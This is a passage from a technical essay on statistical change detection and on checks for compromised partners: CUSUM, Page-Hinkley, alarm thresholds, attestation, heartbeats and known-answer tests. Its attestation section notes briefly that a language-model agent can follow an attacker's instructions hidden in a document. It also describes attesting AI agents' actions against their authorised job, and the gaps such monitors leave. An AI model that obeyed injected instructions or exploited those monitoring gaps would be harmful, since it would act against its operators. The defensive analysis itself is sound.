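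It also takes more computing. Xie and colleagues point out that, except in special cases, the observer can't update the result from a single stored number, but has to keep the outcomes and recheck the possible starting points after every interaction. This is trivial for one partner with a few hundred outcomes, but may not be for a platform that watches millions of sellers. When it isn't, statisticians limit the search to a window of recent outcomes. A related test averages over many possible new rates instead of choosing the best one, but it usually has the same problem.

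The old rate may be unknown too, and assuming the wrong one can make a CUSUM unreliable. Suppose the observer assumes a rate of 0.9 when the partner's true rate has always been 0.8. The sum then rises by an average of 0.019 per interaction, and the test will eventually signal a change even though the partner has never changed. This mistake is easy to make early in a relationship. After 25 interactions, an observed success rate of 0.9 has a standard error of 0.06, so a true rate of 0.8 is less than two standard errors away.

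Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012) designed a test for this situation in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*. They split the record in two at each possible change point and check whether the later part contains more failures than expected by chance. Suppose the ten outcomes in the table follow a record of 90 successes in 100. The partner has then failed 14 times in 110 interactions, with four of those failures in the last eight interactions. If nothing has changed, four or more of the 14 failures would fall in those eight interactions only about 0.9% of the time. This calculation, Fisher's exact test, doesn't use the partner's true success rate.

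The observer checks every split again after each interaction, so one small probability is not enough for an alarm. Ross and colleagues simulated a million unchanged records to set a threshold that would give an average of 500 interactions between false alarms. For simulated partners that failed 10% of the time, the average was 529 or 589, depending on a smoothing setting. For those that failed 1% of the time, it was around 1,000. The test therefore raises false alarms less often than intended with very reliable partners, which generally means it also takes longer to detect a change in them. On simulated data, Ross and colleagues found the test comparable to a CUSUM that was given the failure rates before and after the change.

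Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, reached a similar solution while working on a different problem. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from the results how much reward each one tends to give. Earlier methods for options whose rewards change needed tuning. One of them, based on CUSUM, took the first outcomes from each option as the normal level and then looked for a shift larger than a preset size. Besson and colleagues use a likelihood ratio test that estimates the reward rates before and after each possible change point, so the agent doesn't have to specify the old rate or the smallest change that matters.

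By the same calculation, a longer record makes a change easier to detect. With 100 earlier interactions, the evidence for a change in the ten-interaction example is 3.67, close to the 4.09 for an observer that knows the old rate exactly. With only ten earlier interactions, nine of them successes, it is 2.26, because the observer is less sure how reliable a new partner was to begin with.

Many bandit methods force the agent to try each option from time to time, because otherwise it would never find out that a poor one had improved. An observer can detect a drop in its current partner's reliability without such trials, since it already sees that partner's outcomes, but it needs them to know whether it has a good replacement.

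### Adaptive windows and RaPTaR

Unlike the fixed-length sliding windows in the previous section, an adaptive window grows as long as the partner seems stable and shrinks when it seems to have changed. *Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression* (Wang et al., 2025) describes the best-known version, ADWIN. After each new outcome, ADWIN checks whether the window can be split into two parts that differ significantly. If it can, ADWIN discards the older part.

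Player and Griffiths (2018) applied this method to trust scores in *Addressing Concept Drift in Reputation Assessment*. They used a decision tree to sort partners by visible features such as location, and kept an adaptive window for each type of partner. Their later system, RaPTaR (Reacting and Predicting in Trust and Reputation), assumes that the observer already knows which partners form a group, and that all members of a group behave alike and change at the same time.

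RaPTaR compares the two parts of the window with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each value, the test calculates the share of outcomes in each part that are at or below it, then takes the largest difference between the two shares. This makes it sensitive to any change in the distribution of results, including when a partner's results become erratic but their average quality stays the same. If the observer records only success or failure, the largest difference is just the difference between the two success rates, so the test is most useful when the observer grades each result on a scale.

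RaPTaR tries the newest split first and works backwards, so after a gradual change it keeps only the most recent outcomes. It also records how long each kind of behaviour lasted and what followed it. If a group tends to get worse every winter, the observer can lower its trust in the group before the first bad result, which none of the other tests in this section can do.

Pooling a group's outcomes can help or hinder detection, depending on the cause of the change. If ten partners depend on the same failing network, the observer collects evidence ten times as fast as it would from one. But if an intruder takes over one of the ten and that partner's success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the group's rate falls only to 0.88, which makes the compromise much harder to detect.

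Player and Griffiths tested RaPTaR in simulated networks with three groups of agents whose behaviour changed over time. They measured the average quality of agents' results, on a scale from 0 to 1, over 1,000 rounds and 100 runs. In a network of 20 agents who could all deal with one another, agents that combined the Beta score with RaPTaR averaged between 0.590 and 0.599. The best forgetting factor, 0.9, gave 0.578, and a window of 50 outcomes gave 0.564. Player and Griffiths reported an improvement of 2% to 5% over fixed windows and forgetting. The improvement was smaller in networks where most agents had few neighbours, and RaPTaR did less well when the changes followed no repeating pattern. When they combined RaPTaR with TRAVOS, the trust model of Teacy and colleagues, the results did not differ significantly from those with a forgetting factor of 0.9.

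The results also cast doubt on how much of the gain comes from detecting changes. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test's sensitivity depends on a parameter, *α*, which statisticians normally set at 0.05 or lower. At *α* = 0.8, the test reports a difference in most comparisons even when nothing has changed. Yet with the Beta score, RaPTaR performed best at 0.8, although Player and Griffiths found no significant differences between settings. An observer using that setting would constantly discard old outcomes, much as it would with a small forgetting factor. This may produce a good trust score, but the frequent false alarms would make the test useless for warning of a real change.

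### How the tests compare in simulation

Parhizkar and colleagues compared five methods: the plain Beta score, the Beta score with a forgetting factor of 0.8, a hidden Markov model, RaPTaR, and the Beta score with the Page-Hinkley test. In each simulation, one observer chose among ten partners. Some partners had a fixed success rate between 0.1 and 0.9. The others switched between a good rate (0.7, 0.8 or 0.9) and a bad one (0.1, 0.2 or 0.3).

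The observer first interacted 100 times with partners chosen at random. It then always picked the partner with the highest score until it had collected 500 successes. When the Page-Hinkley test raised an alarm about a partner, the observer stopped using that partner for the rest of the run.

In each of five patterns of change, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the partners could change. The table gives the share of interactions that failed in the 20% and 80% cases, averaged over 100 runs. For RaPTaR, it shows the best of three settings.

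| Pattern | Partners that change | Plain score | Forgetting | Hidden Markov | RaPTaR | Page-Hinkley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn bad for good | 20% | 0.178 | 0.171 | 0.181 | 0.188 | 0.165 |
| | 80% | 0.383 | 0.325 | 0.358 | 0.351 | 0.321 |
| Best partners turn bad for good | 20% | 0.315 | 0.300 | 0.310 | 0.321 | 0.286 |
| | 80% | 0.615 | 0.600 | 0.603 | 0.604 | 0.588 |
| Turn bad, later recover | 20% | 0.159 | 0.158 | 0.168 | 0.178 | 0.158 |
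| | 80% | 0.232 | 0.215 | 0.245 | 0.225 | 0.237 |
| Alternate regularly | 20% | 0.167 | 0.182 | 0.183 | 0.198 | 0.169 |
| | 80% | 0.318 | 0.322 | 0.332 | 0.338 | 0.319 |
| Switch at random each time | 20% | 0.167 | 0.184 | 0.179 | 0.197 | 0.167 |
| | 80% | 0.306 | 0.327 | 0.318 | 0.347 | 0.306 |

Across all 20 combinations, the Page-Hinkley method was significantly better than forgetting in 13, worse in one and not significantly different in six. It was significantly better than the plain score in nine combinations, the hidden Markov model in ten and RaPTaR in 18, and never significantly worse than any of the three.

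The method's one significant loss came when 80% of the partners turned bad and later recovered. It failed in 23.7% of interactions, compared with 21.5% for forgetting. An observer that drops a partner for good can't benefit when that partner improves. When partners switched at random, the method gave the same results as the plain score, because the switches were too brief to trigger the test.

The Page-Hinkley test's advantage over the other methods is mostly small. When 20% of the partners permanently turned bad, an observer using the test would have had about 99 failures before reaching 500 successes, compared with 103 with forgetting, 108 with the plain score and 110 with the hidden Markov model. The advantage over the plain score was larger when more partners changed, reaching about six percentage points in some cases. The advantage over forgetting was never more than 1.4 points in the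 two patterns where partners permanently turned bad.

The margins are small partly because most of the failures had nothing to do with a change. Parhizkar and colleagues calculated how often the observer would have failed if it had used only the best of the unchanging partners from the start. With 20% of partners turning bad, it would have failed 15.6% of the time, against 16.5% with the Page-Hinkley test and 17.8% with the plain score. The margins are also small because the observer had ten partners. Even with the plain score, it switches once its partner's score drops below that of the next best. An observer with a single partner cannot switch, so a late alarm would do more harm.

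The comparison probably favors the Page-Hinkley test somewhat. Parhizkar and colleagues tuned its threshold on the first pattern but tried only one forgetting factor, 0.8, which keeps at most five interactions' worth of evidence. ElSalamouny and colleagues had already shown how much this choice matters. The hidden Markov model had only about ten outcomes per partner to learn from before the main phase, and RaPTaR had no groups to pool and no graded results to examine. All the data came from a simulation with independent outcomes, so the results are weak evidence about partners whose failures come in bursts or who choose when to fail.

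Parhizkar and colleagues also acknowledge that their method would do harm if the best partner got worse but was still better than the rest, because dropping it would leave the observer with inferior partners. They suggest keeping such a partner until a comparable one is available, but they had not tested this.

They didn't report how long the test took to raise an alarm, but we can estimate it roughly from the threshold. If a partner with a long record falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the gap widens by an average of 0.9 − 0.05 − 0.2 = 0.65 per interaction, so it reaches 12 after about 19 interactions, of which about 15 are failures. Even if the partner failed every time, the alarm would not come before the 15th failure. The simulated drops were also much larger than the one in the running example. The smallest was from 0.7 to 0.3, so the results don't show how well the methods would detect a drop from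 0.9 to 0.7.

A delay of that length comes mainly from the threshold. A Page-Hinkley threshold of 12 corresponds to about 14 failures, while a CUSUM threshold of 3 corresponds to fewer than three. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* offers some evidence that the choice of test matters less. When its Page-Hinkley test raised no more false alarms than the detector designed for the task, their overall results differed by less than 1%.

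## Setting the alarm: speed against false alarms

Once the observer has fixed a mean time to false alarm, it can look for the test with the shortest delay. The delay depends on the state of the record when the partner changes, so the observer has to define "shortest". When the partner's reliability drops to 0.7, a CUSUM with *h* = 3 takes about 16 interactions on average to raise the alarm if the sum is at zero, but about 12 if a chance failure has just raised the sum to 1.10.

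### The worst delay, and who chooses the moment

Gary Lorden posed the problem in 1971 using the average delay in detecting a change that comes at the worst possible moment and after the worst possible run of earlier outcomes. Moshe Pollak proposed a milder measure in 1985. It still assumes the worst moment, but averages over the possible runs of earlier outcomes that would not already have raised an alarm.

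The two measures give the same number for CUSUM. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain that the sum never falls below zero, where it starts, so the earlier record can't leave the test further from its threshold than a fresh start would.

Lorden showed that CUSUM approaches the shortest possible delay as false alarms become very rare. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that it is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure, even when false alarms are common. No other test with the same mean time to false alarm has a shorter worst delay. The proof assumes that outcomes are independent and that the observer knows the success rates before and after the change, so it doesn't cover a partner whose rate drops to 0.8 when the test expects 0.7.

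Ross and colleagues note that with success-or-failure data an observer usually can't achieve a chosen mean time to false alarm exactly, because the sum can take only certain values. In the running example, any threshold up to 1.10 raises an alarm at the first failure, which gives a mean time of 10 interactions. With a threshold just above 1.10, the alarm needs two failures with no more than four successes between them, and the mean time jumps to 34 interactions.

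Statisticians disagree about which measure is better in practice. Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du (2013), in *Quickest Change-Point Detection*, prefer Pollak's and call Lorden's overly pessimistic. Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential Change Detection Revisited*, argues that the two describe different situations, because Pollak's measure assumes that the moment of change does not depend on the outcomes so far, while Lorden's allows it to. On this view, Pollak's measure fits a worn component that fails regardless of the partner's recent record, and Lorden's fits an opportunist that knows its own record and can wait to cheat until the observer's sum is back at zero. I find Moustakides's argument convincing for partners that may cheat, and since CUSUM scores the same on both measures, an observer that uses it loses little by planning for the worse case.

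Pollak's version took much longer to solve exactly. CUSUM and the Shiryaev–Roberts test both come close to the optimum when false alarms are very rare, but nobody had a general solution for an ordinary mean time to false alarm, such as 500 interactions. Tajer (2026) offers one in a September preprint, *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection*. He describes a test by the probability that it is still running after each possible record. For a given limit on the delay, he finds the longest mean time to false alarm that any test can achieve, then lowers the limit until that mean time just meets the requirement. The best tests resemble Shiryaev–Roberts, except that the weight on each possible change point and the alarm threshold can vary over time.

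The practical gain looks small so far. In Tajer's calculations for normally distributed measurements, with a false alarm every ten observations, the new method beat a carefully tuned Shiryaev–Roberts test by about 2% at most, though its lead over CUSUM was sometimes larger. He gives an exact formula for successes and failures, but it applies only up to a mean time between false alarms of 1 divided by the old failure rate, which is 10 interactions in the running example. At that limit, the optimal test raises an alarm at every failure. An observer that wants hundreds or thousands of interactions between false alarms can't use the formula, and CUSUM remains a sensible choice.

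### Why the delay grows so slowly

The delay depends on how much each interaction reveals about the change. To measure this, take the evidence that each outcome adds to the CUSUM and average it using the new probabilities:

0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) = 0.154

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new behaviour and the old, and it is also the rate at which the sum climbs after the change. It is measured in nats because the logarithms are natural. It is zero when the two behaviours are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart.

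By Wald's identity, the expected total of a series of random steps equals the expected number of steps times the average step. If we ignore the resets at zero and any overshoot, the sum therefore needs about *h*/0.154 interactions on average to reach the threshold *h*.

The link between *h* and false alarms is less obvious. Veeravalli and Banerjee derive a bound for the Shiryaev–Roberts test, which adds the likelihood ratios for all possible starting points. If the partner hasn't changed, each interaction multiplies every existing ratio by 3 with probability 0.1 and by 7/9 with probability 0.9. The average multiplier is 0.3 + 0.7 = 1, so existing ratios stay the same on average. Each interaction also adds a new starting point, whose ratio averages 1. The total therefore grows by an average of 1 per interaction, and a test that raises an alarm when the total reaches *B* runs for at least *B*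 interactions on average before a false alarm.

CUSUM uses only the largest of these ratios, which can't exceed their sum, so it never raises an alarm earlier than a Shiryaev–Roberts test with *B* = *eʰ*. Its mean time to false alarm is therefore at least *eʰ*. Putting the two halves together gives the central law of the subject:

delay ≈ ln(mean time to false alarm) / information per interaction

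No other test can improve on this rate once false alarms are rare enough. According to Xie and colleagues, Lorden proved this for his own measure and Tze Leung Lai proved it for Pollak's.

The next table gives approximate values for the running example, calculated from the probabilities of the possible sequences of outcomes. Delays are counted from the first interaction at the lower rate, assuming the sum starts at zero.

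| Threshold *h* | Mean time to false alarm (interactions) | Detection delay (interactions) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 240 | 16 |
| 5 | 2,100 | 29 |
| 7 | 16,000 | 42 |

Each increase of 2 in the threshold makes false alarms seven to nine times rarer and delays detection by only 13 more interactions.

The law describes this trade-off well but overstates the delay. It predicts a delay of 36 interactions for a mean time of 240, 50 for 2,100 and 63 for 16,000, each about 20 too high. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (Xie, Moustakides and Xie, 2022) states the law with its error term, and the error here does stay roughly constant as false alarms become rarer.

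An observer should therefore choose *h* by simulating an unchanged partner. This gives a much better threshold than the textbook choice, which is the logarithm of the mean time the observer wants between false alarms. The textbook choice relies on a guaranteed mean of *eʰ*, which is safe but very cautious. At *h* = 5 the guaranteed mean is 148 interactions, but the actual mean is 2,100. An observer that wanted 2,100 and set *h* = ln(2,100) = 7.65 would take 46 interactions to detect the change instead of 29. Ross and colleagues mention an approximation formula that serves the same purpose as the simulation.

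The size of the drop affects the detection delay far more than the threshold does. The next table shows the information per interaction for a partner whose reliability starts at 0.9, and the added delay when the observer makes false alarms ten times rarer. It assumes that the observer has tuned the test to the size of each drop.

| New success rate | Information per interaction (nats) | Extra delay for ten times fewer false alarms |
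|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.012 | 188 |
| 0.80 | 0.044 | 52 |
| 0.70 | 0.154 | 15 |
| 0.50 | 0.511 | 4.5 |
| 0.20 | 1.363 | 1.7 |

Halving the drop from 20 percentage points to 10 cuts the information to less than a third. The information also depends on the starting reliability. A partner that falls from 0.99 to 0.90 yields 0.145 nats per interaction, almost as much as one that falls from 0.9 to 0.7, because failures were rare before.

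The time to a false alarm also varies widely around its mean. With a mean of 2,100 interactions, the chance of a false alarm in the first 200 is about 9%. An observer that expects a relationship of known length may prefer to limit the chance of any false alarm during it. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) takes this approach and finds that the detection delay still grows only with the logarithm of the length. In the running example, limiting the chance of a false alarm to 5% over 1,000 interactions requires an *h* of about 7.2, which gives a delay of 43 interactions.

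### Choosing the threshold by cost

Suppose the partner does $10 tasks. If its success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the observer loses an extra $2 per interaction on average. Suppose also that a false alarm costs $20 in needless checking, and that a change comes once in 5,000 interactions. Over 5,000 interactions the observer can then expect to pay

$20 × 5,000 / (mean time to false alarm) + $2 × delay

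| *h* | Cost of false alarms | Cost of delay | Total | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $417 | $32 | $449 | 5% |
| 5 | $48 | $58 | $106 | 30% |
| 6.3 | $13 | $74 | $87 | 61% |
| 7 | $6 | $84 | $90 | 76% |
| 9 | $1 | $110 | $111 | 96% |

The total is lowest near *h* = 6.3. Raising the threshold by 0.1 lengthens the delay by 0.65 interactions, which costs $1.30 per change, and makes false alarms about 10% rarer. This pays as long as false alarms cost more than $13 per change. The general rule is:

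best mean time to false alarm = (cost of a false alarm × interactions between changes × information per interaction) / (cost of each interaction with a changed partner)

Here that is 20 × 5,000 × 0.154 / 2, or about 7,700 interactions.

The observer will rarely know these inputs well, but rough estimates are enough. The threshold *h* depends on their logarithm, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two moves *h* by only 0.7. In this example, such an error raises the total cost by about 5% or less. By contrast, a threshold of 3 results in five times the total cost of the best threshold.

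Higher stakes call for a lower threshold. If each interaction with the changed partner cost $200 instead of $2, the best mean time between false alarms would fall to 77 interactions and the threshold *h* to about 2, so two failures in a row would raise the alarm. The observer would accept many false accusations to avoid larger losses from detecting a change late. The calculation assumes that every interaction after the change costs the same, which is reasonable for most faults but not for a partner that cheats.

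### How many alarms are real

The last column of the cost table shows that only about 1 alarm in 22 is real at *h* = 3, although the test detects the change in 16 interactions. The partner changes once in 5,000 interactions, while chance produces about 21 false alarms over the same period. At *h* = 7, roughly three alarms in four are real.

As with Shiryaev's rule, much depends on how often partners change. If the partner changed once in 50,000 interactions instead of once in 5,000, only about a quarter of the alarms at *h* = 7 would be real, so an observer that replaced its partner at every alarm would mostly be dismissing good partners.

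A low share of true alarms isn't always a reason to raise the threshold. If a false alarm leads only to a cheap check, an observer can accept that most of its alarms are false. It should worry more if each false alarm ends a valuable relationship, because the example's cost of $20 per false alarm would then be far too low.

### Watching fifty partners

Suppose the observer deals with 50 such partners, once a day each. With *h* = 5, each partner triggers a false alarm every 2,100 days on average, so the observer gets one every 42 days. To get back to one every 2,100 days, it must make false alarms 50 times rarer for each partner. Because *h* grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, it rises by only ln(50) = 3.9, to about 8.9. The detection delay grows from 29 interactions to 54.

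Whether the observer should raise the threshold *h* depends on how many of its partners are likely to change. If each of the 50 changes once in 5,000 interactions, real alarms also become 50 times more frequent, and 30% of alarms are still real. The trade-off for each partner is the same as before, so the best threshold is still 6.3. Raising it makes sense if the observer can investigate only a few alarms a month, or if changes are much rarer. If there is one change in 5,000 days among all 50 partners, each partner changes once in 250,000 interactions, and the best threshold is about 10.2.

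*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a survey of methods for watching many data streams, notes that controlling the mean time to false alarm for each stream roughly controls the number of false alarms overall, but that an observer may care more about the proportion of its alarms that are false. Statisticians call the expected value of this proportion the false discovery rate. In the running example, keeping false alarms to about 5% of all alarms requires a mean time to false alarm of about 95,000 interactions per partner, which means *h* = 8.8 and a delay of 53. These figures don't depend on the number of partners, as long as the partners all change equally often and independently of one another.

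*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) also considers another target, the probability that at least one reported change is false, which suits cases where a single wrong accusation would do serious damage. One of its procedures lowers the threshold for the remaining streams when several already show strong evidence of a change. An observer could use this when partners share a supplier or a network, since several are then likely to go wrong together.

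However, an observer seldom watches all its partners equally. It gives more work to those that have done well, so the outcomes it sees depend on earlier outcomes. *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (2025) studies this problem for sensors that can be switched on and off. It presents three procedures that, under suitable conditions, control the false discovery rate even though the observer chooses which streams to watch.

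### Where the law breaks down

Even a small error in the estimate of the old success rate can make false alarms much more frequent. If the observer estimates a rate of 0.9 from 100 interactions, it is quite possible that the true rate is 0.88, in which case the mean time to false alarm at *h* = 5 falls from 2,100 interactions to about 800. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) calls the effect of such errors profound. Because the actual mean time depends on the estimate, it varies by chance between observers, and the average over many observers can be acceptable even when some of them get constant false alarms. An observer with a short record should choose a higher threshold or use a test that doesn't need the old rate.

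The test is much slower to detect a change smaller than the one it was designed for. With the threshold *h* set to 5, it detects a drop to 0.7 in 29 interactions but takes about 260 to detect a drop to 0.85. Raising *h* to 7 adds 13 interactions to the first delay and more than 400 to the second. *An CUSUM Test with Observation-Adjusted Control Limits in Change Detection* (2023) proves a similar pattern for a variant of CUSUM. The detection time grows in proportion to the threshold after a large change, but exponentially after a small one, as the time to a false alarm does.

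With the same mean time to false alarm, a CUSUM designed for the smaller drop, to 0.85, would still need around 190 interactions to detect it, because each interaction provides so little information. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that the generalised likelihood ratio test, which estimates the new rate from the data, follows the same logarithmic law for drops of any size, but it is also limited by how little information each interaction provides.

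Slow drift combines both difficulties, and it has no single change point for the test to detect. Suppose the partner's failure rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point per interaction, from 10% to 30%. For the first 86 interactions the rate stays below 18.6%, so the CUSUM designed for a drop to 0.7 still tends to fall. The expected total then takes about another 86 interactions to reach the alarm threshold of 5. Chance failures will often raise the alarm sooner, but the partner may well be failing a quarter of the time before the observer notices.

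The main problem with dependent outcomes is that they cause more false alarms. Suppose a partner still fails 10% of the time, but its failures always come in pairs because each network outage spoils two tasks. Each outage then adds 2.20 to the sum, so three outages close together are enough to pass *h* = 5. If failures were independent, it would take at least five of them. The mean time to false alarm falls from 2,100 interactions to about 320.

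The theory can handle this if the observer knows the pattern. In the general version that Veeravalli and Banerjee describe, the observer calculates the probability of each outcome given all the earlier ones. The second failure of a pair then adds no evidence of a change, because it was certain under both the old behaviour and the new. The guarantee of *eʰ* still holds, and the logarithmic law also holds under further conditions, with the long-run average information per interaction in place of 0.154. But the observer needs a model of how failures cluster both before and after the change, and it may have little data on how they cluster afterwards.

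Finally, a rarely used partner provides very little evidence. At one interaction a month, a delay of 29 interactions lasts almost two and a half years. *Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection with Composite Post-Change Distribution* (2014) considers observers that limit how many observations they take, and starts from a lower bound on the delay that applies to every test. When observations are scarce, no choice of threshold can bring the delay below that bound. A backup supplier used only in emergencies produces no outcomes between them. Its CUSUM stays where the last interaction left it, however much the supplier has changed, and the first new evidence may be a failure during the next emergency.

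## Checks that can find a compromise or fault before harm is done

An observer can't detect a compromise or fault from outcomes while the partner still does all its work correctly, so the observer has to inspect or test the partner. Inspections take time and money, so the observer does them at intervals, and an intruder may attack between them.

### The race between the check and the intruder

Suppose the observer checks the partner every *T* hours, and each check is certain to find a compromise. An intruder takes control at a random moment and then waits before doing any harm. The wait lasts *w* hours on average and follows an exponential distribution, which means that however long the intruder has already waited, it is as likely as ever to strike in the next hour. If the next check is *u* hours away, the intruder is still waiting at that point with probability exp(−*u*/*w*). The takeover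 can fall anywhere between two checks, so *u* can be anything from 0 to *T*. Averaging over these possibilities gives

chance that the check comes first = (*w*/*T*) × (1 − exp(−*T*/*w*))

| Time between checks | Chance that the check comes first |
|---|---|
| 4*w* | 25% |
| *w* | 63% |
| *w*/4 | 88% |
| *w*/10 | 95% |
| *w*/50 | 99% |

When *T* is much shorter than *w*, the intruder strikes first with a probability of about *T*/(2*w*), so halving the interval halves the risk.

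The observer can use this to decide how often to check. Suppose a check costs 10 cents, a compromise happens once in 1,000 days and costs $5,000 if the intruder strikes before the next check, and intruders wait four days on average before striking. Checking every *T* days costs $0.10/*T* a day, and the expected loss is about $5 × *T*/8 a day. The total is lowest at *T* = 0.4, or roughly every ten hours, when the checks and the expected loss each come to 25 cents a day. Without any checks, the expected loss would be $5 a day. The best interval changes with the square root of these inputs, so quadrupling the loss only halves the interval.

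Real checks miss some compromises, and whether checking more often helps depends on why. If each check has a random 50% chance of finding any given compromise, then checking every *w*/4 finds it before harm is done in 72% of cases, compared with 88% for a perfect check, and more frequent checks can make up the difference. But if the check can't detect half of all compromises, perhaps because it examines files and those intruders don't alter them, it succeeds in only 44% of cases, and more frequent checks can't raise that above 50%. The observer should then add a different kind of check instead of repeating the same one.

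A fixed schedule also gives a safe period to any intruder who knows it. If the attack takes half of *T* and begins just after a check, it always ends before the next one. If the observer checks at random moments with the same average gap, a check interrupts the attack 39% of the time. Random checks do slightly worse against intruders who don't know the schedule. With an average gap of *w*/4, they interrupt the attack 80% of the time, compared with 88% for regular checks.

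### Attestation

Attestation examines the partner's software instead of its work. It relies on hardware that the partner's own software can't alter, such as a trusted platform module (a security chip) or a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that the hardware isolates even from the operating system. A typical exchange goes as follows:

1. As the partner starts up, the hardware takes a hash of each component before running it. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the number. The hardware combines each hash with the result so far, so a component loaded later cannot erase the record of an earlier one.
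2. The observer sends the partner a random number that it has never used before.
3. The hardware signs the combined hash and the random number with a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for.
4. The observer checks the signature and confirms that the random number is its own, which rules out an old report. It then compares the combined hash with the value for approved software.

If an intruder has replaced a program file, its hash no longer matches the expected one, even if the new program has not yet done anything wrong. Attestation is therefore one of the few methods that can raise an alarm before any harm is done.

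According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a successful check is evidence that the remote system was launched with approved software in a genuine trusted environment. The strength of that evidence depends on the isolation hardware, the manufacturer's attestation service and how recent the list of approved software is. An outdated list also causes false alarms, because the check fails if the partner's owner installs a legitimate update before the observer hears of it.

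Few observers could keep such a list for every partner they deal with. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes an architecture that gives this job to a specialist verifier. The partner sends its evidence to the verifier, and the observer relies on the verifier's result, so the observer must trust the verifier too. The standards are still incomplete. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards, published the architecture in 2023 and a format for attestation claims in 2025, but *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) cites the formats for the verifier's results as drafts dated May 2026.

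For an agent built on a language model, the hardware can measure the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) as well as the program that runs it. *Who Governs the Machine?* also describes the Trusted Agent Platform, which runs several agents in one protected virtual machine and combines their measurements into a single attested identity. Agents that deal with each other often run on different companies' hardware. *AI Identity* (2026) reports on CrossGuard, which lets protected environments from Intel and AMD attest to each other. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies attestation to an agent's guardrail, the software meant to keep it from doing harm.

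Attestation has two large gaps. The first is the time since the last measurement. Suppose the partner starts with approved software on Monday, and on Tuesday an intruder exploits a bug to take over the running program without changing any file. A report signed on Wednesday may still contain Monday's measurement. Asking for reports more often would not help, because they would repeat the same measurement. The observer needs hardware or software that measures the program while it runs, or it must make the partner restart from approved files, which at least removes an intruder present only in memory.

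The second gap is that approved software can do harm when it receives hostile input. A language-model agent may follow an attacker's instructions in a document it reads, even though every file remains exactly as the observer approved it. Attestation also fails to detect any fault already in the approved version.

Researchers have tried to close these gaps by attesting to more than the files. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) traces this work from early systems that measured code to later ones that check a program's properties while it runs. The paper also presents AEGIS, a system for AI agents on high-performance computing clusters. AEGIS attests to whether an agent's observed actions satisfy constraints derived from the agent's authorised job, and looks for patterns across agents that share a cluster. If the job is to train a model on one dataset, for example, a constraint might forbid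 the agent from opening any other.

A check on actions can catch an agent that is following hostile instructions, which a check on files cannot. But the check can't run until the agent attempts an action, so it warns of harm in advance only if the system holds the action until the check finishes. A harmful action that falls within the authorised job would still pass.

### Silence as evidence

A partner's failure to respond is also evidence of a possible fault. Many distributed systems use heartbeats, short messages that each machine sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. The observer raises an alarm after a certain number of messages are missing. Because networks sometimes lose messages, a lower threshold detects failures sooner but raises more false alarms, the same tradeoff as when the observer monitors outcomes.

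Suppose the partner sends a heartbeat every minute and the network loses 5% of them at random.

| Missing heartbeats in a row before the alarm | Mean time to false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 minutes |
| 2 | 7 hours |
| 3 | 6 days |
| 4 | 117 days |

Each extra minute of waiting makes false alarms about 20 times rarer, which follows from the logarithmic law in the previous section. A missing heartbeat is certain if the partner has stopped and has a probability of 0.05 if it hasn't, so it provides ln(1/0.05) = 3.0 nats of evidence. When a partner's reliability drops from 0.9 to 0.7, each interaction provides only 0.154 nats on average. Detecting a complete stop therefore takes about one-twentieth as many observations as detecting this partial decline.

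A false alarm of this kind also tends to end with the next heartbeat, which shows that the partner is still there. The observer should therefore consider how long its false alarms last as well as how often they occur. If it only pauses new work while it waits, a false alarm that lasts a minute does little harm. However, the table's figures apply only if heartbeats are lost independently, and a network outage can block many in a row from a partner that is working properly.

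A sensor's silence can also reveal a compromise. An attacker who wants to capture a sensor in a field, copy its secret keys and reprogram it may have to take it off the network. Suppose the work takes 30 minutes and the neighbouring sensors expect a heartbeat message every minute. An alarm after ten missing heartbeats leaves 20 minutes before the sensor can return under the attacker's control. Random losses would almost never produce ten in a row, though a storm or a flat battery could. Once the sensor is back, it may work perfectly for weeks, and the gap in its heartbeats could be the only sign of the attack. The neighbours should therefore treat a sensor that returns after a long silence as a new one and inspect it before they rely on its readings.

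This works only if the takeover causes a gap in the heartbeats. An intruder who enters over the network may never interrupt them, and one who has copied the keys can send heartbeats from another device while working on the captured one. Signing and numbering the heartbeats stops an attacker from replaying old ones, but it doesn't help once the attacker has the keys.

### Known-answer tests

In a known-answer test, the observer gives the partner a task whose correct result the observer already knows. This is most useful when the observer can't judge ordinary work. If a partner translates documents into a language the observer doesn't read, the observer can't tell a bad translation from a good one, and so has no outcome data to test.

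Suppose 5% of the tasks are disguised tests, and that a sound partner always passes them while a changed one fails half. Each task then has a 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 probability of exposing a changed partner. The chance of exposing it within 100 tasks is 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or 92%, and detection takes 40 tasks on average. The tests use 5% of the partner's capacity.

If a sound partner sometimes fails, a single failed known-answer test is weak evidence of a change, so the observer has to combine results with a method such as CUSUM. In the running example, a CUSUM with *h* = 5 took 29 interactions to detect the drop from 0.9 to 0.7. If the observer can judge only the known-answer tests, which make up one task in 20, collecting 29 results takes 580 tasks.

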